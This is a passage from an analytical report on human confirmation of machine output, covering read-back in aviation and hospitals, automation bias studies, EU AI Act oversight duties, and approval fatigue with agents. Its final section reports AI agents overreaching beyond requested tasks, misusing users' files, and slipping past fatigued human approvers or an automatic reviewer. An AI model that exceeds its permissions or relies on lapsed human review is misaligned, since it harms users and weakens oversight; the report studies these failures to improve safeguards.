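Helmke and colleagues give a realistic value for e. On recordings of Isavia's controllers, with a word error rate of 2.9%, their rules extracted 92.3% of commands correctly and 4.3% wrongly, leaving about 3.4% with no entry. If controllers corrected 80% of the wrong entries, 0.9% of all commands would stay wrong, and if they corrected only half, 2.2% would. Pre-filling would then be safer than manual entry only if controllers got more than about 1–2% of commands wrong when entering them all by hand. The missing entries are probably less dangerous than the wrong ones, since a blank is easier to notice than a plausible but wrong altitude.

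A voice payment with confirmation should likewise be compared with typing the amount, since customers can also type 50 instead of 15. But a wrong radar label does less immediate harm than a wrong payment, because the pilot has already received the instruction by radio and the controller can correct the label afterwards. These trials test how well speakers check a record of their command, but the record doesn't carry out the command.

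### Verbal orders and telephoned results in hospitals

Hospitals borrowed read-back from aviation. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommend it for medication orders given by telephone and for critical test results given verbally. The person taking the message repeats the drug and dose, or the patient's result, so the caller can correct any mistakes.

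For *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery*, Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues (2012) surveyed surgical staff at a Denver hospital that at the time used read-back only for critical test results. About half of those invited replied, and 83.7% of the 92 respondents agreed that read-backs in surgery would significantly reduce verbal errors. The most common objection was lack of time, which 62% called a significant barrier. Because the survey recorded only opinions, it can't show how many wrong results or orders a read-back would have stopped.

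In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, Ryan, Williams and colleagues (2025) watched trauma teams at a US hospital and measured how often staff repeated orders aloud, which they call closed-loop communication. The hospital had earlier given a young woman the wrong type of blood after an incomplete verbal order. Nurses repeated 111 of 151 medication orders (73.5%) and 13 of 21 blood orders.

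The observer recorded the timing of 60 repetitions, and in 34 the nurse had already given the drug or blood. A repetition at that point can reveal a mistake, but the doctor can only try to treat the consequences. If the sample of 60 is typical, nurses repeated only about a third of medication orders in time to prevent an error.

Even a prompt read-back confirms only that the listener heard the order, which may itself lack essential details. Only 14.1% of medication orders included the drug's name, dose and route (how to give it). Omitting the route was less serious than it may seem, because staff often assume that trauma patients receive drugs intravenously. Of 100 orders checked for units, only four stated one. A nurse who hears "give another 50" can repeat those words perfectly without either person establishing which drug the doctor means.

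The rate also depends on how a closed loop is defined. Ryan and colleagues counted any audible repetition. An earlier study they cite, on children's trauma care, also required the doctor to acknowledge the repetition, and found a closed loop for only 26% of orders. The stricter definition is closer to what prevents errors, since a read-back can catch a mistake only if someone listens to it.

All these percentages measure compliance. To measure how many errors read-back prevents, an observer would have to record what the doctor ordered, what the nurse repeated, and whether the doctor corrected any difference before treatment. The tower tapes provided equivalent information for 19 errors. The trauma study did not, so its 73.5% is not a detection rate.

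### Trained speakers and casual users

Unlike bank customers, controllers are trained to listen for errors, use fixed phrases designed to prevent confusion between numbers, and can check a pilot's position on a screen. If they still miss between a tenth and half of wrong read-backs, a bank shouldn't assume that its customers will catch nearly all errors in their payments. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments with 40 errors, even customers who caught 89% of the errors would let about four wrong payments through.

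Customers have some advantages too. They usually make one payment at a time, while a controller may be planning the next instruction during a read-back. Customers also know what they owe and stand to lose their own money. No study here compares the two groups directly, so the controllers' rates are a starting point for testing rather than a forecast.

Speech software also makes errors much more often than pilots do. Pilots misstated about one read-back in 290 on the tower tapes, whereas the best recogniser in *VoiceCodeBench* got at least one value wrong in nearly a third of recordings. Customers who meet errors more often may listen more carefully, or they may tire of the questions. Controllers' results don't show which, because pilots are almost always right. Customers may also trust a machine's version of what they said too readily, which is a form of automation bias.

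The fixed phrases are easier to transfer to software, because the designer controls what it says. Cardosi and colleagues recommend naming the kind of value along with the number. In one incident, a pilot told to turn to heading 270 replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took both numbers as headings, but the pilot was changing altitude, and the aircraft came too close to another. Like a pilot who says "roger", an assistant that answers only "OK" does not repeat the command, so the customer has little to check.

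Speaking more slowly may also help. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, the same controller gave complex instructions at two speeds. A wrong read-back or a request to repeat followed 5% of the instructions given at 156 words a minute and 12% of those given at 210. Setting the speed of a synthetic voice once for every customer is simpler than retraining thousands of controllers.

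Software also has an advantage over a trauma team because it can require confirmation before acting. In an emergency, a nurse may give a drug before repeating the order, whereas a payment service can withhold the money until the customer has heard the amount and approved it.

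## Automation bias and the detection of machine errors

Holding a payment for approval helps only if the customer notices that the amount, £50, is wrong. An air traffic controller listening to a read-back is checking another person, whereas the customer is checking a machine. Experiments in aviation and medicine have found that people who see a machine's answer often miss errors they would have caught on their own.

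### Automation bias, complacency and reasonable trust

van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them.

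A customer who remembers saying "fifteen" but approves "£50" makes an error of commission. If the app highlights words transcribed with low confidence, but not "fifty", a customer who checks only the highlighted words and sends the money makes an error of omission. Any system that requests confirmation only for low-confidence words, like the one Peng and colleagues built, risks causing errors of omission.

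Complacency means monitoring a machine too little. It can lead to automation bias, but either can occur without the other. A customer who taps Pay without reading the amount is complacent, even if the amount is right. If the customer instead reads "£50", remembers saying "fifteen" and decides the phone must have transcribed it correctly, they have checked the payment but still shown automation bias by deferring to the phone.

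Checking very little is sometimes reasonable. Suppose 999 payments in 1,000 are right, a right payment gains 1 unit, and a wrong one loses 10, as it might for a coffee. Under the cost rule, the expected loss from not asking is 0.011, far less than the 0.3 units of effort a question takes. If a wrong payment loses 1,000, as it might for a house deposit, the expected loss is about 1.0, and skipping the check would be complacent.

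It can also be hard to tell whether someone has deferred to a machine or learned from it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who revised their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. Sometimes the output drew their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than their own judgement. When they changed only their level of confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

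### When the machine is wrong

Early experiments used flight simulators. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to watch gauges that were always accurate, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

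*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect among doctors. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The last column of the table converts the results into how many of the 12 wrong suggestions an average radiologist overcame.

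| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Wrong suggestions overcome, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers probably overstates the harm. Both percentages come from assisted readings, and a reader could score well when the suggestion was correct just by copying it. Unassisted accuracy would probably fall between the two.

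The 19.8% figure is more useful for designing a confirmation gate because it measures nearly the same thing as the detection rate in the cost rule. With a cost of 10, a detection rate of about 0.2 lowers the threshold for acting without asking from 0.97 to 0.86.

The experiment's numbers do not apply to everyday use. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than in systems used clinically, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level can be misled, but it does not show how often this happens in a screening clinic.

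The best recent evidence on errors of omission comes from a study in which researchers tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. According to Sánchez's account, median sensitivity on the cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This 32-point drop is a more direct measure of harm than the one in the Dratsch experiment because it compares readings of the same cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. However, the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

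Experience only reduced the bias in the mammogram experiment, but it seems to have fully protected the most experienced readers in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in arteries, and the AI sometimes marked one that was not there. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but only seven of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only 30 readings in each group, the last result is weak evidence that experts are immune.

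### Advice from language models and from people

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make wrong advice more convincing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and left them all unchanged for the other half.

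The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a 14-point difference after adjustment. If the planted errors did no harm on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points. Looking at the machine's advice was optional for the physicians, but this did not prevent the harm.

People may be no worse at resisting wrong guidance from machines than from other people. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces and asked whether each was real or synthetic. Every face came with guidance, which was wrong half the time. Some participants believed the guidance came from an AI, and others believed it came from people.

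On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right pieces of guidance and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones, so they rejected 57% of the wrong guidance but also 24% of the right guidance. They agreed with slightly more of the wrong guidance when it was labelled as coming from an AI (17.9 of 40) than from people (16.7), but overall agreement did not differ significantly between the two groups. Sánchez describes a similar result among physicians, whose accuracy fell about equally whether the same wrong advice was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

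If so, having a clerk instead of the app ask "Fifty pounds, is that right?" would do little to reduce the error, because the clerk's confidence would push the customer towards "yes" in the same way.

Participants in Pearson and colleagues' study were right 66% of the time overall, about the same as the 67% for people without guidance in an earlier study. Correct guidance seems to have helped about as much as incorrect guidance hurt. If the guidance had been right 95% of the time and people had responded to it the same way, they would have been right about 75% of the time. A tool can therefore cause automation bias and still improve decisions overall.

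Large trials of breast screening have had similar results. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Screen-reading workload fell by 44%, and cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common. The AI surely misled some readers, but its benefits outweighed the harm.

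Other results show no sign of automation bias, or even the opposite problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a clinical trial in which a chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. Some doctors received the chatbot's assessments and others did not. An automatic classifier could barely tell the two groups' notes apart, and their tests, diagnoses and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors apparently did not copy the chatbot, but the result does not show whether they would have caught an error in its assessment.

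In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One proposed explanation is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, but the trial did not test this. A confirmation gate would also be less useful if overcautious customers rejected correct payments.

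### Why rare errors are easy to miss

In most experiments on automation bias, the machine is wrong far more often than a usable product would be. Two older lines of research suggest that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare or the machine behaves consistently.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel, and step in when an automated engine monitor missed a fault. Volunteers whose monitor had constant reliability caught about a third of the missed faults, while those whose monitor alternated between more and less reliable periods caught about four-fifths. When watching the monitor was their only task, people detected its failures well in both conditions. A customer who has stopped to make one payment may therefore be better at catching errors than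 a clerk who approves payments while answering the phone.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Spotting a wrong amount in a short sentence is easier, so these figures may not apply to payments, but people checking payments probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

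A bank that tests its confirmation screen on a sample with many errors could therefore overestimate the detection rate. Suppose half the payments in the test are wrong and customers catch 93% of them, but in real use only 1% are wrong and customers catch 70%. Out of 1,000 real payments, three wrong ones would get through, instead of the 0.7 expected from the test results.

A better recogniser can also make its users less vigilant. If 40 payments in 1,000 are wrong and customers catch 90%, four get through. If an upgrade cuts the errors to ten but customers then catch only 70%, three get through. The bank sends only 25% fewer wrong payments even though the recogniser makes 75% fewer mistakes. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this an accuracy-trust paradox and concludes that more capable systems will be harder to supervise. They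 may well be, but that would not necessarily make them more dangerous. If the recogniser made only two errors per 1,000 payments, at most two wrong payments would get through, even if nobody checked anything.

Users also struggle to learn how reliable a machine is, because an error they miss looks to them like a success. A customer who fails to notice three wrong payments counts them as correct and has more reason to trust the app. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, which was in use at hundreds of US hospital sites before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to notice the overall pattern.

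Errors were frequent in the experiments, which gave people more practice at detecting them and more reason for doubt, so detection could be lower in everyday use. But the researchers also chose or planted the errors, and some of the mistakes real machines make are more obvious, so detection could also be higher.

### Remedies

Warnings are the easiest remedy to implement. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them using an invented disease in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Participants classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, first 60 with an AI's suggestions and then 25 alone. The AI made systematic errors that participants could have seen, since the proportions were never closer than 60 to 40.

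In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. Although the first two messages contain the same information, stressing the errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and bias also helped. In a third, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

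Warnings do not work in every setting. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. A permanent notice in a payment app that "speech recognition can make mistakes" also has the weakness that it appears beside every payment, right or wrong, so it does not help the customer tell them apart.

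Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, others in which they increased it, and a meta-analysis that found no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they can be persuasive without reflecting how the system reached its answer. An explanation such as "fifty pounds matches your usual plumber's bill" could make a wrongly transcribed amount more convincing.

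Flagging the specific cases that deserve doubt looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each score was the average of three other language models' ratings. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

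The trial cannot show which part of the help produced the gain. If it was the traffic light, much of the gain came from a second machine check and would shrink whenever the other models made the same mistake. A payment app could similarly run a second recogniser and mark the amount when the two disagree. But if both wrongly transcribed the amount as "fifty", a green light would encourage the customer to approve the error.

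A more direct approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that interrupted quick acceptance, including one that asked people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but the most effective designs were also the least popular. A voice system can similarly ask the customer to type or repeat the amount before it shows "£50", and hold the payment unless the two amounts match.

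Dratsch suggested accountability as a remedy in *AI bias may impair accuracy*, a news article from the radiology society RSNA, but the mammogram experiment did not test it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested it with a flight simulation in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Bank customers already have a stake in the accuracy of their payments, so telling them they are responsible may add little. It could do more for a clerk who has the evidence needed to check.

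The case for training is weaker. All the physicians who received wrong advice from ChatGPT-4o had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without being enough. Skills can also fade. In four Polish centres, experienced doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before routine use of AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients in the two periods could explain part of the fall.

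### Speakers and reviewers

How far these findings apply to spoken commands depends on what the checker can compare the output with. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again but has to interpret it. The participants who counted coloured cells could read the evidence easily, and some still followed the AI. Speakers should catch errors more easily than radiologists because they remember what they said. However, they can't see the original command beside the "£50" on the screen, and a customer who is unsure of the price may accept the phone's version.

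A reviewer with the recording is in a similar position to the radiologist. A reviewer who sees only the transcript has nothing to compare "fifty" with. Missing the error is then not automation bias, because the reviewer has no contrary evidence to ignore. Warnings, training and accountability can't supply that evidence. They may make the reviewer suspicious of everything, which would delay correct payments without revealing the wrong ones.

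Reviewers who can play the recording may still choose not to. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Letting reviewers play the doubtful two seconds of audio with one tap would probably raise the detection rate more than a warning would.

None of the experiments described here compares speakers with reviewers who cannot hear the audio. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) comes closest to studying speech, since its AI made suggestions to doctors during spoken consultations. It found some signs of over-reliance, but the doctors were judging medical suggestions, not checking a record of their own words.

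In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could plant a few errors among many correct transcripts and show the same transcripts to the speakers, to reviewers with the recording, and to reviewers without it. They would need to count both the errors each group caught and the correct commands it rejected, since a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

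The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

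The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Article sets no minimum detection rate. A provider might meet the second duty with a warning, even though Vicente and Matute's participants who received a warning still made more errors with the AI than others made without it. Vicente and Matute also criticise current legislation for not defining what adequate human supervision involves or what skills overseers need.

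The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that fall under EU product-safety law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same dates for the oversight duties specifically. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to the Article's wording.

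A voice assistant that pays a plumber is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act just because it moves money. The Act's high-risk list does include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, where a misheard address could send an ambulance to the wrong street. A bank outside the scope of Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, may still have duties under payment and consumer law.

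Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from a distance by their faces. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. Exceptions apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

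A second checker helps most when the two are unlikely to miss the same errors. If each catches half the errors independently, together they catch 75%. If the software wrongly transcribes an amount as "fifty", two bank clerks who read only the transcript would both see "fifty", so the second would add almost nothing.

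## Approval prompts and fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's scrutiny of confirmation requests as the requests accumulate. A customer confirming one payment to a plumber can give it their full attention, but someone who uses a voice agent all day to book trips, send messages and pay bills may face dozens of requests, most of them for correct actions. The evidence on approval fatigue comes mostly from typed or scripted tasks rather than speech, and much of it concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on a person's computer. Spoken requests may tire people sooner because a listener can't skim them.

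### Why people stop reading

People respond less to a signal the more often it repeats, an effect called habituation. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they receive from coding agents. One had worried about the requests at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar ones. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in a later survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These are self-reports, and the researchers think the share who have become less careful is probably higher.

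Time pressure makes approval fatigue worse. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another described having a deadline in three hours and not intending to read anything. People use agents to save time, so those in the greatest hurry have the most reason to approve prompts without reading them.

In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they look harder at unexpected requests. This extra scrutiny helps when an agent unexpectedly tries to erase a disk, but it helps less with a misheard amount, because a request to pay a familiar plumber £50 looks ordinary.

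Reading a prompt carefully also helps little if the prompt leaves out what matters. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that coding agents usually show the command they want to run, but not its effect on the user's files. A routine command to build a program can trigger a hidden script that copies the user's login keys, and the prompt doesn't show this. A voice agent creates the same problem if it asks "Shall I go ahead with the payment?" without giving the amount.

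Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned off approval prompts, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and six reports fall into both groups.

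The reports can't show how often approval fails, because few people complain publicly when a prompt works. The causes of the reported problems also overlap, with the model's own mistakes contributing to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218.

### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of approval prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

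The rate alone doesn't support that conclusion, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Let x be the share of requests that are wrong, d the detection rate, and r the share of right requests that the user refuses. The approval rate is

(1 − x)(1 − r) + x(1 − d)

Two users can have the same approval rate even if one catches every wrong request and the other catches none. If 3% of requests are wrong and a user refuses all of those and no others, the user approves 97%. If 1% are wrong and a user misses them all but mistakenly refuses 3% of the correct requests, the user also approves about 97%, but this review is worse than none because it blocks only correct requests.

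Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may well think harder about plans, but part of the gap may also be because they more often want to change a plan than an individual action.

Approval rates also leave out actions that nobody had to approve. According to the same article, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and more experienced users grant more autonomy.

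A planted error gives much better evidence, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers did coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

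The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, which probably lowered the overall figure. Anthropic published the study to support a product change that replaced most prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

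The automatic reviewer would be less useful against misheard words. It compares the agent's commands with the user's messages, without seeing the agent's reasoning. In a voice cascade, the user's message would be the transcript, so the reviewer couldn't detect a misheard amount without the recording. Even in coding, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic says it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

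### Standing rules that still ask

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set rules in advance, such as "never delete anything", which the software would then apply without asking again. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, so they avoided the fault Zhong and colleagues found in coding agents.

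Yan compared three designs:

- **Approval of every action**: the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Model review**: a language model had sorted the actions beforehand. Eight ran automatically, and the participant decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules**: the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

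| | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt showed it | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most actions the tasks required went ahead under all three designs.

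The rules gave weak protection because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. There were 245 cases of overreach across the 35 participants. The rules automatically blocked 31 of these and allowed 15. The other 199 went back to the participants, who explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

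Some of those approvals contradicted answers participants had given about similar actions before the simulated day. Participants were prompted about 56 overreaching actions that matched an earlier answer of "never", and they approved 24 of them. Every use of private information in the scenario was overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked any legitimate action. Participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

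Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, since people may like an unrequested offer. Among those asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call lowers the approval rate to 32% in that group and 61% in the group using standing rules, so the gap between the groups doesn't depend on that call.

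People with standing rules saw fewer prompts but approved more of the overreach in them, so fatigue alone would not explain this pattern. Perhaps having chosen "ask" made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan could not test why they approved more. The approval rates are not strictly comparable, since people with standing rules saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". That can't account for the whole gap, because 60% of overreach still went ahead under standing rules when automatic blocks and executions are included.

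The study was also limited to one short simulated day with no real money or data. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

For a voice payment, a rule such as "ask before spending" leaves the customer's attention as the only safeguard. A rule such as "never pay this plumber more than £20 by voice" would stop a £50 payment even if the customer had stopped listening. Yan suggests that software look for patterns in a user's approvals and propose narrower rules for the user to confirm, but those patterns may result from fatigue. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, so an app shouldn't stop asking because a customer has approved ten payments to a plumber.

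### Why more prompts can protect less

A confirmation gate stops a wrong action only if the system asks about it and the person catches it. If c is the share of wrong actions that lead to a prompt (the coverage) and d is the share of those that the person catches (the detection rate), the gate stops c × d of all wrong actions. Asking more often raises c but may lower d. The numbers in this table are invented.

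| Design | Prompts | Coverage (c) | Detection rate (d) | Wrong actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the riskiest actions | 20 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Ask about everything | 200 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Out of 100 wrong actions, 28 get through the first design and 50 get through the second, which also requires people to answer ten times as many prompts. The second design would let fewer wrong actions through than the first only if people kept catching more than 72% of the errors across all 200 prompts.

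The selective design depends on how well the system can predict which actions are wrong. With the same detection rates, it stops more errors than asking about every action only if its 20 prompts cover more than about 56% of the wrong actions. If the system picked 20 of the 200 actions at random, it would cover about 10% of the errors and stop 9%. If the recogniser gives "fifty" a high confidence score, the system may not ask about the plumber payment, unless payments are on a fixed list of actions that always need approval.

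The cost rule treats each question separately, with a fixed detection rate. But fatigue from one question can also make users less likely to catch errors when they answer others. Suppose the 20 prompts cover 80 errors in every 100, and a designer adds many more questions about playing music and setting alarms. If the detection rate then falls from 90% to 80%, eight more of those 80 errors get through. The extra questions are worthwhile only if the harm they prevent outweighs the harm from those eight errors plus the effort of answering the questions.

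### Measuring whether approval works

An operator can't assume that people are checking an agent's actions just because the software requires a click. In a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that a bank use its logs to judge whether they are. The bank should classify an agent as acting only with human approval if the logs show that people take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If people accept by reflex, the bank should classify the agent as working largely on its own, whatever its settings. Hsu and colleagues name several possible measures, each of which misses something different, but set no pass marks.

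An operator can estimate the detection rate directly by planting harmless errors. It occasionally shows a wrong proposal, records the person's answer, and blocks the action even if the person approves it. For a speech system, the planted errors should resemble real ones, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", since an absurd amount would make the check look better than it is. Planting many errors can also inflate the result, but the estimate is imprecise when there are only a few. If reviewers catch 10 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Showing customers false versions of their own payments could damage their trust, so a bank may prefer to test consenting staff or volunteers, though their results may not match those of customers who don't expect a test.

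**Rejection and edit rates** are easy to collect, and a rate near zero is a reason to look closer. But rejections might fall because people have become careless or because the recogniser has improved. The count also includes refusals of correct payments, for instance when a customer changes their mind. Edits are more informative when the log keeps both versions, since a change from £50 to £15 suggests a misheard word, while a change of payment date may not.

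Decision times can show that someone didn't check. A customer who says "yes" before the voice has reached the amount can't have heard it. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of checking, because the customer may have been talking to someone else. The time needed also depends on the question. People can read "£50 to the plumber" in a second or two, but an itinerary takes longer. In Yan's experiment, participants who were asked to approve each action averaged about eight seconds per decision and still approved 40.3% of the overreach. An operator that rewards slower answers may only teach people to wait before they click.

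In **sampled second reviews**, reviewers check a sample of the actions that people approved for real errors. Suppose customers correctly reject 20 of 1,000 payments, and a second reviewer checks 200 of the 980 approved payments and finds two errors. If the sample is typical, about ten errors got through in total, so customers caught about 20 of 30, or 67%. An estimate based on two errors is rough, and when errors are rare, a useful sample may take reviewers many hours to check.

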